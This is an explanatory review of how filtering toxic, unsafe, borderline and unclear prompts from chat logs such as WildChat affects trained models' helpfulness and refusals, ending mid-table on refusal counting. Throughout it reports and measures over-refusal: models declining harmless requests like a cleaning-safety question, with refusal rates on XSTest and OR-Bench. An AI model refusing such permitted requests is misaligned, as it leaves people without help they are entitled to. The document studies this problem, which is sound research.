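# Unsafe and ambiguous prompts in user-chat training data: how filtering them affects helpfulness and refusals

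## What are user-chat datasets, and what can be filtered out of them?

A user-chat dataset, or chat log, is a record of real people's conversations with a chatbot. Developers turn these logs into instruction data, which pairs prompts with answers, and use it to train language models to behave as assistants. Two large public logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, hold about a million conversations each. Users typed whatever they wanted, so the logs contain requests for sexual, violent and illegal material, requests that only look harmful, requests too vague to answer, and junk. Developers must decide what to filter out before training, and that decision can change how helpful the model is and what it refuses.

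A parent about to clean the bathroom might ask a chatbot which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. A sensible answer would say never to mix bleach with ammonia or acids, and much of that is on the bottle. A model trained on this question paired with "I can't help with that" would learn to decline, while one trained on it paired with the sensible answer and a warning to open a window would learn to help. If a filter instead deletes the question and its answer because of the words "poisonous gas", the model's behaviour depends on whatever similar examples remain. If most of those show would-be poisoners being refused, the parent may be refused too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in which harmless wording in harmful training examples itself comes to trigger refusals.

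### Where the logs come from

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering the public free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. They put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site that hosts AI demonstrations, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Visitors did not need an account, but before chatting they had to agree to the collection, use and sharing of their data, then confirm in a second window that it could be published. Between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, the services recorded about 2.7 million turns, each consisting of one user message and its reply. The researchers joined these into conversations by matching earlier text, IP addresses and browser details. They set aside about 14,700 conversations for a benchmark and released the other 1,039,785, which came from 204,736 IP addresses, a rough proxy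 for the number of users.

Those users are not representative of the general population. Zhao and colleagues expect people in IT to be overrepresented because of where the chatbots were hosted, and suspect that anonymity attracted users with requests they would not have made under their own names.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected the million conversations in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* between April and August 2023 from a free website where visitors could chat with 25 different models. Users consented through the site's terms of use. The researchers kept unsafe conversations and attached the output of OpenAI's moderation tool to each message. They also deliberately left in repeated and low-quality prompts so that the dataset would reflect real use. Other researchers gather conversations that have already taken place. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compiled the 142,808 conversations in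 *ShareChat* from links that users had chosen to make public on five platforms. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 ChatGPT users provided their own histories, which contained about 138,000 conversations.

How people came to be in a chat dataset affects what they typed. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a simple classifier to identify which of seven datasets a conversation came from without seeing the chatbot's replies. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. A result about filtering one dataset may therefore not hold for another.

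Chat logs differ even more from datasets created specifically for instruction training. Experts wrote the 15,011 examples in Dolly, and a language model generated the 52,002 prompts in Alpaca. Zhao and colleagues found that the average prompt has about 20 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) in Alpaca, 110 in Dolly and 296 in WildChat. Toxic prompts are almost absent from Alpaca and Dolly, so their makers didn't face the question of what to filter in the same way as people who work with chat logs. A model trained only on these two datasets also sees few borderline requests from real users.

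### How a log becomes training data

The direct way to train a model on chat logs is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded answers to users' prompts. For each example, training raises the probability of each token in the recorded answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the raw WildChat log this way and got a working assistant.

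*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) explains that developers normally mask the prompt, so the model conditions on the user's words but isn't trained to produce them. This matters for filtering because an unsafe prompt doesn't by itself teach the model anything bad. The model learns from the reply, which in a raw log is whatever the chatbot said at the time, including its refusals. In multi-turn conversations, some developers train on every reply and others only on the last one, which changes how many of those old refusals the model copies.

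A developer can also keep the users' prompts and discard the replies. Zheng and colleagues recommended this because most replies in their log came from weaker open models. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) did it with WildChat in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to write new replies. The refusals in the resulting dataset come from Llama instead of ChatGPT.

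Much of the later evidence comes from training on preference pairs. A preference pair is two answers to one prompt, one marked as better (chosen) and one as worse (rejected). In one of their methods, Jin and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt, scored them all, and took the highest and the lowest as the pair. The scores came from a reward model, a model that rates answers. Developers usually train one on earlier comparisons, and in the standard form that Lambert sets out, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

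P(A beats B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains on the pairs. Write x for the prompt, c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one. Let π be the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability that a frozen copy gives to it, typically a copy of the seed model, from which the round of training starts. For each pair, DPO pushes up the quantity

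log σ( β · [ log( π(c given x) / π₀(c given x) ) − log( π(r given x) / π₀(r given x) ) ] )

The bracket compares how much the probability of the chosen answer has changed, relative to its starting value, with the same change for the rejected answer. The constant β scales that comparison. Since only the difference matters, the chosen answer must become more likely relative to the rejected one, but its own probability need not rise.

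*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the chosen answer limits what DPO can achieve, and that making the rejected answer worse helps little once there is a clear gap in quality between the two. The scoring therefore matters a lot for borderline requests. If the reward model gives a polite refusal a higher score than a plain answer to the bathroom question, the refusal becomes the chosen answer and DPO trains the model towards it.

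The user's next message is another useful signal in chat logs. Jin and colleagues found that 26.5% of user messages in WildChat were retries of an earlier request with some feedback. They used that feedback to rewrite the disappointing replies, and paired each rewrite with the original. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on user satisfaction inferred from the latest message. This approach needs care with unsafe material, because someone who was refused help with fraud will also sound dissatisfied.

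### Five kinds of troublesome prompt

A toxic prompt is one that a toxicity or moderation classifier flags for its content. A request for a steamy love scene between two adult characters would often be flagged, although many people would see no harm in it. An unsafe prompt asks for something harmful, however mild the wording. "Write a friendly text that gets my neighbour to tell me her bank PIN" is unsafe but contains no offensive words. Some prompts are both toxic and unsafe, but many are only one. Studies also define "unsafe" differently, so a figure for unsafe prompts is hard to interpret without knowing how the study identified them.

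A borderline prompt is one that resembles a harmful request but is harmless, or one whose harmfulness depends on intent or context. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Asking how to pick a door lock is reasonable for someone locked out of their house but worrying from a burglar, though both may use the same words.

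The remaining problems, unclear and noisy prompts, are unrelated to harm. An unclear prompt leaves too much doubt about what the user wants, like "make a ceer model paragraph", which Zhao and colleagues quote from WildChat. A noisy prompt contains no usable request, such as half a line of an error message pasted in by accident. When the LMSYS team built *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of hand-labelled conversations, they removed "non-informative and noisy content" before anyone judged toxicity.

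The word "ambiguous" has several meanings in this research. Zhao and colleagues list the "ceer" prompt under "Ambiguity", and Zheng and colleagues write of filtering out "trivial or ambiguous" prompts to get good test questions. Both mean unclear wording. In discussions of safety, the word can also mean a borderline prompt, which is clearly worded but has a doubtful purpose. *Keep the Best, Forget the REST* applies the word to preference pairs, which its method filters out of DPO training when they are ambiguous. A finding that removing "ambiguous" data improved a model may therefore concern unclear wording and have no bearing on borderline prompts.

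### What a filter can remove

Prompt filtering removes a prompt and all its answers, and the reason need not be safety. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assume that a poor prompt tends to produce poor and widely varying answers, so they judge each prompt by the quality of its rejected answer and the gap in reward between the chosen and rejected answers. This test doesn't measure whether a prompt is harmful, but it could still remove borderline prompts if a seed model helps in one sample and refuses in the next.

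Response filtering removes or replaces answers based on their content. For example, a developer might delete every refusal or replace each one with a helpful reply. Under SFT, deleting a prompt's only recorded answer leaves nothing to train on, so it has the same effect as filtering out the prompt. Replacing the answer keeps the prompt but trains the model to respond to it differently.

Refusals are not easy to find either. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of answer: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a change of subject, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as giving general information that the user cannot act on, without a phrase like "I'm sorry, I cannot". From here on, "refusal" means any answer that declines all or part of a request, including a vague non-answer. A filter that searches for stock apologies would miss the vague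 refusals.

A developer can filter preference data by dropping pairs of chosen and rejected answers. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, has a judge model score both answers and keeps the pair only if the chosen answer reaches a threshold and the rejected answer falls below it. It drops pairs in which both answers score well because the contrast is too weak to be worth training on. Whether it keeps a pair with one helpful answer and one refusal depends on how the judge scores refusals.

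The coarsest option is to remove the whole conversation, which also removes its harmless turns. If a user spends nine turns on the plot of a novel and one on an explicit scene, the filter removes all ten. The public release of WildChat already leaves out conversations flagged as toxic. The public copy of WildChat-1M that Suh and Chang used contains 837,989 conversations, about a fifth fewer than the WildChat paper reports. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 and is named after the roughly 4.8 million conversations collected, but Suh and Chang put the public version, after toxicity filtering, at about 3.2 million. Two studies that both trained on "WildChat" may therefore have started from rather different data.

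### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

Sorting requests by whether they are harmful, and answers by whether they refuse, gives four outcomes.

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless request** | Over-refusal | Ordinary help |
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal | Harmful compliance |

Over-refusal, which some papers call false refusal or exaggerated safety, is refusing a harmless request. Harmful compliance is giving substantial help with a harmful request. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) analyses the two failures together because a bad model can score well on either one alone. A model could avoid all harmful compliance by refusing everything, which would make it useless, or avoid all over-refusal by refusing nothing. Some borderline prompts can't be classed as harmless or harmful until somebody decides what the user probably meant, which is one reason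 benchmarks for over-refusal disagree.

The same table describes training examples. Suppose a developer removes every prompt that a toxicity classifier flags. This removes harmful compliance, as intended, but it also removes correct refusals of flagged prompts and any harmless prompts flagged by mistake, whether the chatbot refused them or helped. The harmless prompts that sound alarming but received a helpful answer are the examples that could teach a model to answer the parent's question about bleach.

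Filtering may remove examples that teach a model bad behavior, but it may also remove examples that teach it when not to refuse. No known study has tested which effect is larger by filtering WildChat in different ways, training a model on each version, and counting how many harmless requests each model refuses. Existing studies have each measured one part of this process, often on other data, and the connections between their results are inferred.

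## How much unsafe material do real chat logs contain, and can it be found reliably?

Zhao and colleagues measured toxicity in WildChat with two automatic classifiers. Detoxify, an open model that scores text for traits such as insults, threats and obscenity, flagged 8.12% of user messages, and OpenAI's Moderation tool flagged 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, and both flagged 3.73%. A developer could therefore report that about 4% or about 10% of WildChat user messages are toxic, depending on whether it requires both tools to agree. The *R.I.P* study's count of unsafe WildChat prompts is higher, at 12.27%.

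Both tools flag only about 36% of the messages that at least one of them flags (3.73 / 10.46). That overlap is much higher than chance would produce, since they both flag 3.73% of all messages, while two unrelated tools with the same rates would both flag about 0.5%. But filtering with Detoxify alone would leave in 38% of the messages Moderation flags, and filtering with Moderation alone would leave in 54% of those Detoxify flags.

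### What the classifiers are looking for

Some of the disagreement is about thresholds. Detoxify gives each message a score, and researchers have to choose the threshold above which a message counts as toxic. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.1, which is low. OpenAI's tool applies its own thresholds.

The tools also detect different kinds of content. Sexual content makes up 88.51% of the user messages that Moderation flags in WildChat, or about 5.4% of all user messages. That leaves only 0.7% flagged solely for other content, such as violence or hate. A developer who deletes everything Moderation flags will therefore mostly remove sexual content. Any effect on the model's refusals will probably be greater for erotica than for questions about weapons.

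The kinds of unsafe material found in a log can depend heavily on the classifier. In *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 conversations that people had published through share links, a cheap language model screens each conversation, and a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, scores and categorizes those that get through. As of September 2026, this process had flagged 14,998 conversations, or 6.15% of those it scored. It put 84% of the flagged conversations under misinformation and only 13% under sexual content. People presumably publish less erotica than they write, which would explain part of the contrast with WildChat. The rest is largely because OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation.

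Four systems also labeled individual messages in the same collection, and the highest flag rate was nearly three times the lowest. Detoxify, this time with a threshold of 0.5, flagged 1.69% of messages, and OpenAI's tool flagged 2.79%. A pair of Claude models flagged 2.98%, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 4.80%. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's tool covered only 57% of the messages, mostly from the platforms that came first in the files.

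Even the ranking of platforms by toxicity can change with the detection tool. *ShareChat* compares chatbot replies from five platforms. Detoxify flagged the largest share of replies from Claude (6.4%, compared with 3.7% for Grok), while OpenAI's tool flagged the largest share from Grok (6.3%, compared with 3.1% for Claude). The Claude sample was small (946 conversations), so its rates are uncertain.

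### Chat logs against other instruction data

The table shows how often OpenAI Moderation flagged prompts in several datasets. The tool is imperfect, but its rates differ greatly between real users' prompts and prompts produced for training. The *ShareChat* rate comes from a later run, and OpenAI may have changed the tool by then.

| Dataset | User messages that Moderation flags | Source of the prompts |
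|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | Anonymous visitors to a free ChatGPT service |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | Visitors to a site for trying out models |
| *ShareChat* | 2.9% | Conversations that users chose to publish |
| Open Assistant | 0.53% | People writing example dialogues |
| Alpaca | 0.01% | A language model |

Alpaca's rate amounts to about five prompts in 52,002.

WildChat's rate is about twice that of LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues suspected that anonymity attracted such requests, and it probably explains part of the difference. *Trust No Bot* (2024), an analysis of personal disclosures in chat logs, warns that WildChat's collection method may have given people an incentive to bring sensitive or disallowed tasks there. Someone who wants explicit stories but doesn't want them attached to an OpenAI account has an obvious reason to use a free service with no login. So although 6%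 fairly describes what this service received, it is a poor estimate of what people ask chatbots in general.

The replies, from which a model learns in supervised fine-tuning, also contain flagged material. Moderation flags 5.18% of the chatbot's messages in WildChat and 4.12% in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, it flags a larger share of replies than of user messages, so some unflagged prompts must have received flagged replies. A developer who screens only the prompts will miss those replies. In *ShareChat*, toxic users tended to get toxic replies, but the correlation between the toxicity scores of the two sides of a conversation was only 0.45 to 0.66 across platforms, too weak to judge a reply by its prompt alone.

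### How much the classifiers miss

None of these percentages measures how often a classifier is right. To measure that, people have to read and label the prompts. LMSYS did this for ToxicChat, using 10,166 prompts from the April 2023 traffic of its Vicuna chatbot demo. To save work, the researchers treated prompts as non-toxic if Perspective, an existing toxicity tool, scored them as very unlikely to be toxic. They estimated from a trial that this would miss one in 48 toxic prompts. Four researchers labelled the other 5,634 prompts by hand. Across the full dataset, 7.18% of prompts were toxic, and 1.78% were jailbreaks, meaning attempts to trick the chatbot into dropping its restrictions.

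Against such labels, a classifier's precision is the share of flagged prompts that are toxic, and its recall is the share of toxic prompts that it flags. OpenAI Moderation had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, so its flags were usually right but it missed about 88% of the toxic prompts. Perspective had higher precision, at 90.9%, but a recall of only 2.7%. HateBERT, a model for detecting abusive language, flagged 77.3% of the toxic prompts, but about 15 of every 16 prompts it flagged were not toxic.

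LMSYS attributes these tools' poor performance to their training data, much of which came from social media, where people post abuse directly. Chatbot users instead make requests, often politely. In one ToxicChat prompt, a user requests a ranking of races by IQ, uses no offensive words and ends with "Thanks!" When the researchers trained a small classifier on half of their own data and tested it on the other half, recall rose to 68.7%, with 75.9% precision.

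The 11.7% recall doesn't imply that the true rate of toxic messages in WildChat is many times 6%, because recall measured on ToxicChat may not apply to other datasets. A tool with that precision and recall would flag about 1% of ToxicChat's prompts, but Moderation flags 3.08% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the same website. ToxicChat covers only the opening prompts of English conversations, with noisy ones removed, and the version of the tool may also have differed. The low recall does show that if Moderation didn't flag a prompt in 2023, this was weak evidence that the prompt was harmless.

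Later tools do better on the same prompts, though not well. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. On ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation scored 25.4 out of 100, Llama Guard 2 scored 47.1, the original Llama Guard 61.6, GPT-4 68.3, the paper's own classifier, also called WildGuard, 70.8, and Aegis-Guard 73.0, the best result. Llama Guard 2 scored lower than the original, so a newer version isn't always an improvement. It scored 94.0 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that researchers assembled for testing, but only 47.1 on ToxicChat, whose prompts come from real users. The ToxicChat score is much more relevant to choosing a filter for a chat log.

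People also disagree about which prompts are harmful, which limits how good such scores can get. Rao and colleagues had three people label each item in their test set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful and 0.50 on whether a response was. The test set uses the majority label and excludes items on which no two people agreed, so it leaves out some of the hardest cases. The ToxicChat annotators agreed on 96.11% of a trial batch, but toxic prompts were rare there, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two people who each marked 7% of prompts as toxic at random would agree about 87% of the time.

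### Why one label is not enough

WildGuard's most useful feature for studying refusals is that it separately labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Most earlier tools gave only the first two labels, or only the second.

Rao and colleagues use the question about killing a Python process to show why the third label is needed. A helpful answer and a refusal to discuss violence both contain no harmful content, so a classifier that detects only harm would label them the same. A developer who wants to keep borderline prompts but discard bad refusals of them needs to find harmless prompts paired with refusals, which a harm label alone can't identify.

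Refusals are easier to identify than harm. The annotators' agreement on refusals was 0.72. On a test built from XSTest, a set of prompts that includes many harmless ones with alarming wording, GPT-4 detected refusals with an F1 of 98.1 and WildGuard with 92.8. Searching for stock refusal phrases scored 71.0. For a tool without a refusal label, a shortcut is to count every response it labels safe as a refusal, which scored 64.1 with Llama Guard 2.

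WildGuard's training data is a weakness when it comes to classifying chat logs. The data includes 1,888 prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, half labelled harmful and half harmless by OpenAI Moderation. That tool missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, and these labels include its mistakes. The prompts from real users make up only about 2% of the training set. Most of the rest is text that language models generated for the dataset, including harmless prompts designed to look dangerous.

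### How a filter catches harmless prompts

Even an accurate filter can remove many harmless prompts, because most prompts are harmless. Suppose, hypothetically, that 600 of the 10,000 prompts in a log (6%) are unsafe. A filter that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the others would remove 540 unsafe prompts and 470 harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| **600 unsafe prompts** | 540 | 60 |
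| **9,400 harmless prompts** | 470 | 8,930 |

Of the 1,010 prompts that the filter removes, 47% are harmless. In general, if p is the share of unsafe prompts, t the share of them that the filter catches and f the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags, then

harmless share of what the filter removes = (1 − p)f / [ (1 − p)f + pt ]

When unsafe prompts are rarer, a larger share of the prompts the filter removes are harmless. If only 1% of the prompts were unsafe, the same filter would remove 90 unsafe prompts and 495 harmless ones, so 85% of the prompts it removed would be harmless.

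The filter's 470 mistakes among 9,400 harmless prompts will fall mostly on borderline prompts, because these look like unsafe ones. That matters more than losing 470 prompts at random. Suppose that 500 of the harmless prompts are borderline and that 400 of the mistakes fall on them. The filter then deletes 80% of the harmless borderline prompts and less than 1% of the ordinary ones, yet the overall loss is only 5% of harmless prompts.

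Few people check what real filters remove, so their accuracy is hard to judge. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran Llama Guard 2 over two large sets of instruction data. It flagged 2.6% of Tulu (roughly 24,000 examples), a mixture that includes about 94,000 WildChat conversations, and 0.9% of SmolTalk (roughly 9,000 examples), which is mostly synthetic. One of the flagged Tulu examples is ordinary medical advice, which the classifier treats as unsafe because specialised advice is on its list of hazards. A flagged SmolTalk example is a request for help programming a casino game, which it classified as non-violent crime. Djuhera and colleagues concluded that most of the flags reflect an oversensitive filter, but they based this on reading examples and did not measure a false-positive rate.

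Llama Guard 2 may also have missed some harmful requests. It flagged only 2.6% of the Tulu examples, which is surprisingly low given that about 12% come from datasets built to teach safe behaviour, and those contain many harmful requests. It may have been classifying the answers, many of which are refusals and therefore harmless.

The next version of the classifier, Llama Guard 3, also labelled some harmless prompts unsafe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted 200 harmful prompts for *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a study of how models phrase refusals. They kept only candidates that it labelled unsafe, but still had to remove harmless requests to rewrite a piece of text. A classifier could flag a request such as "Correct the grammar in this threatening letter I received" because the letter contains a threat, even though the user received the threat and is asking for help.

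### Whose prompts the filter removes

Fiction writers lose the most when chat logs are filtered for toxicity. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used OpenAI's o4-mini to identify which of 573,453 English WildChat conversations included a user asking for fiction, and checked its labels against 300 conversations they had labelled themselves. They then compared the results with WildChat's own toxicity labels, which mark a whole conversation as toxic if either Detoxify or Moderation flags any message in it.

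About 35% of the fiction conversations carried the toxic label, compared with 17% of all conversations, which implies a rate of about 7% for everything that isn't fiction. Fiction makes up 34% of the English conversations and 71% of the flagged ones. Removing all the flagged conversations would cut fiction's share to 27%.

Much of this fiction is erotica, and labelling erotica as sexual content is correct. Whether the developer should then delete it depends on what the model is for. But at least 15,500 of the flagged fiction conversations were not among those that o4-mini classed as explicit. Some of these are surely erotica that o4-mini missed, since it found only 69% of the explicit conversations in the hand-labelled sample. Others may be war, horror or crime stories that the classifier flagged because a character makes a threat.

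A small number of people account for most of this material. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When they counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share of the log fell from 34% to 7.1%. A toxicity filter may therefore be removing conversations from a few hundred very persistent users, which could reduce the variety of the data less than the raw count suggests.

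Flag counts like these can't show whether classifiers also flag harmless prompts more often when people write in a dialect, mention their religion or sexuality, or ask about sexual health. Finding out would require labeling harmless prompts from each group by hand and comparing the false alarm rates.

### Which WildChat?

The public releases of WildChat already leave out the conversations with the toxic label. The table sets them beside the complete versions.

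| Version | Conversations | Toxic-labelled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat-1M, complete | 1,039,785 | Included |
| WildChat-1M, public | 837,989 | Left out |
| WildChat-4.8M-Full | About 4.74 million | Included |
| WildChat-4.8M, public | 3,199,860 | Left out |

Filtering removes a larger share of conversations than you would expect from the message-level rates, because one message flagged by either tool is enough to remove a whole conversation. This rule lets through fewer toxic conversations than requiring both tools to agree, but it also removes conversations that either tool flags by mistake.

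*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the filter removed 1.54 million conversations from the larger release, or about 32%, compared with 19% for WildChat-1M. Users may have become more interested in toxic material, but much of the later traffic looks like scripts sending the same messages repeatedly, so the 32% is weak evidence about ordinary users. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in daily conversations late in the log and restricted its main analysis to data from before September 2024. When the user-simulator study filtered the public version for frequently repeated wording, it discarded 76% of the English conversations.

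The filtered version of WildChat is also easier to get. *Eudaimonia* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the 3.2-million-conversation release "public, non-gated", which implies that researchers have to apply for the full one. Studies don't always make clear that they used the filtered version. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes WildChat as a record of unfiltered conversations and gives the complete total of 1,039,785, but starts its analysis from 478,498 English transcripts. Subtracting the toxic-labelled conversations from the English total in *AI Fiction in the Wild* leaves 478,583, just 85 more. Such a close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and suggests that the study began with filtered data. It then dropped conversations that opened with an immediate refusal, which makes it a poor place to look for over-refusal.

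The filtering does not remove all unsafe material. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of story writing that used the most recent version of WildChat, reports that erotic, explicit and toxic content was still prevalent after many rounds of reading. Some researchers add their own filters. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) started from the non-toxic part of WildChat-4.8M and then removed every conversation that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*, because one user had filled the log with stories about them. This is a quick and probably effective way to remove that user's conversations, but if the filter simply matches the names, it also removes unrelated ones, such as questions about Yuri Gagarin.

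The main difficulty for research on refusals is that the "unfiltered" baseline has already been filtered. An experiment might remove unsafe prompts from the public release and compare the resulting model with one trained on the whole release, but both datasets lack the conversations that Detoxify or Moderation flagged, rightly or wrongly. If the two models refuse equally often, that may be because the first filter had already removed the prompts that would have made a difference.

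## How are helpfulness and over-refusal measured?

Studies of training data often measure helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and WildBench, and *R.I.P* reports results on all three. In each test, a strong language model grades answers to a fixed set of prompts. Builders of helpfulness tests filter their prompts, as builders of training sets do. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless borderline prompts, and the best-known collections are XSTest and OR-Bench.

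### How the helpfulness tests score answers

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model as good as the baseline scores 50%.

The judge favours long answers. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked it for as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a regression to the judge's preferences, using the same function σ as the reward-model formula:

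P(tested model preferred) = σ( m + b · tanh(d / s) + k · g )

Here m is the general difference in quality between the model and the baseline, d is the difference in length between their two answers, s is the standard deviation of d, and b is how strongly the judge favors longer answers. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long matters less than going from short to long. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others, where g is the difficulty of the instruction and k is how much that difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline.

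Setting the length term to zero estimates what the judge would prefer if both answers were equally long. Averaging this estimate over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. On this measure, the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 Turbo score 41.9% and 51.6%, much closer than without the correction. The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

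Refusals could distort this correction because they are short and usually lose. The regression may then attribute some of the loss to length and score an over-refusing model too high. Dubois and colleagues worried about a similar trick, in which a developer truncates a model's weak answers, and they limited how much the length term can explain. The correction also needs each model to give both long and short answers, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

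Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*) built Arena-Hard by selecting 500 prompts from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline's on a five-point scale. It makes each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, because judges can favour whichever answer they read first. A statistical model turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a win rate.

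Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) built *WildBench* from 1,024 tasks in WildChat conversations that they arranged to keep out of the public release. For each task, the judge works through a checklist of five to ten questions, such as whether an essay reaches the 1,200 words the user asked for. It can then grade the answer alone from 1 to 10, or compare it with answers from three baseline models. In a comparison, an answer earns 1 point for being much better, 0.5 for slightly better and 0 for a tie, and loses the same amounts for being worse. A slight win counts as a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters.

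### What those tests leave out

Lin and colleagues removed toxic conversations from WildBench to test ability rather than content moderation. They also dropped requests of fewer than 10 tokens, and reviewers removed tasks that made no sense.

To build Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo give each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, and they discarded prompts with fewer than six points. One of the qualities is asking for a specific output "without leaving any ambiguity", so an unclear prompt could pass only if it had the other six. They also kept offensive content out of the final set.

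It is less clear whether AlpacaEval's instructions were filtered for safety. Dubois and colleagues describe them as representative of what people typed into a demo of the Alpaca model, and don't mention a safety filter. Even without a filter, over-refusal would barely change a model's score. Suppose 8 of the 805 instructions are borderline, and a model that used to win half of them now refuses and loses all 8. Its win rate would fall by only 0.5 points.

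It makes sense to screen the prompts in a test of ability, because many that people type are too easy or too vague to tell a good model from a mediocre one. Li and colleagues applied their selection method to WildChat and compared the selected prompts with 250 WildChat prompts picked at random. Model rankings based on the selected prompts had a 91.5% correlation with human voters' rankings, compared with 45.5% for the random prompts.

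Arena-Hard and WildBench therefore can't show what a model lost by never training on unsafe or unclear requests. A developer could delete every such prompt, get a model that refuses the parent's question about cleaning products, and still see both scores go up. The higher scores would be evidence of better answers to clear, inoffensive requests. These tests would detect over-refusal only if the model also refused ordinary requests, such as debugging code.

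### Prompts that only look harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless question can resemble a harmful one. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or a figure of speech. Others have a harmless target, such as a fish to gut, or a harmless setting, such as a video game. The rest cover definitions, historical events, nonsensical questions about discrimination, and private details of public or fictional figures. All are single English questions, and some are fairly contrived, such as one asking for James Bond's social security number.

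The researchers then made 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without the unsafe prompts, a model that helps with anything would get a perfect score. Mistral-7B-Instruct came close to this, fully or partly refusing only 1.6% of the safe prompts but fully complying with 64% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2, with Meta's original instructions, fully or partly refused all the unsafe prompts and 59.6% of the safe ones.

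XSTest soon became too easy. By 2024, Llama 3 could answer nearly all of its safe prompts, according to Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, who used language models to produce a much larger and harder test:

1. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm.
2. After removing duplicates, the researchers had Mixtral rewrite each request into five prompts that should be harmless but still likely to trigger refusals. They told it to avoid fictional settings and giveaway words such as "legal".
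3. Three other models voted on whether each prompt was safe. If they flagged one, an unmoderated model answered it, and the prompt could still get in if they judged the answer safe.

This produced 80,000 prompts. About 1,000 of them form a hard set of prompts that at least three leading models had refused. Another 600 prompts, which failed the safety check, serve as toxic controls.

The toxic prompts matter as controls because models that refuse more of them also tend to refuse more safe prompts. Across 32 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was 0.89. On the hard set, GPT-3.5-Turbo's refusal rate fell from 57.4% in the March 2023 version to 12.7% in the January 2024 version, but the later version refused only 62% of the toxic prompts.

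Some of the prompts that OR-Bench labels safe are probably unsafe. Cui and colleagues calculated that if 10% of the rewritten prompts were toxic, 1.8% of those that passed the vote would be toxic, or about 1,400 of the 80,000. They think the true rate is lower. But any harmful prompts are likely to be more common in the hard set, which contains only prompts that models refused, so some refusals on that set may be correct.

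### Counting refusals

The easiest way to count refusals is to search answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Another is to have a language model classify each answer. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own reading of the answers on XSTest. The table shows the percentage of safe prompts that each method counted as refused, including partial refusals where the method could detect them.

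| Model | Read by people | Keyword search | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | 59.6 | 48.4 | 36.0 |
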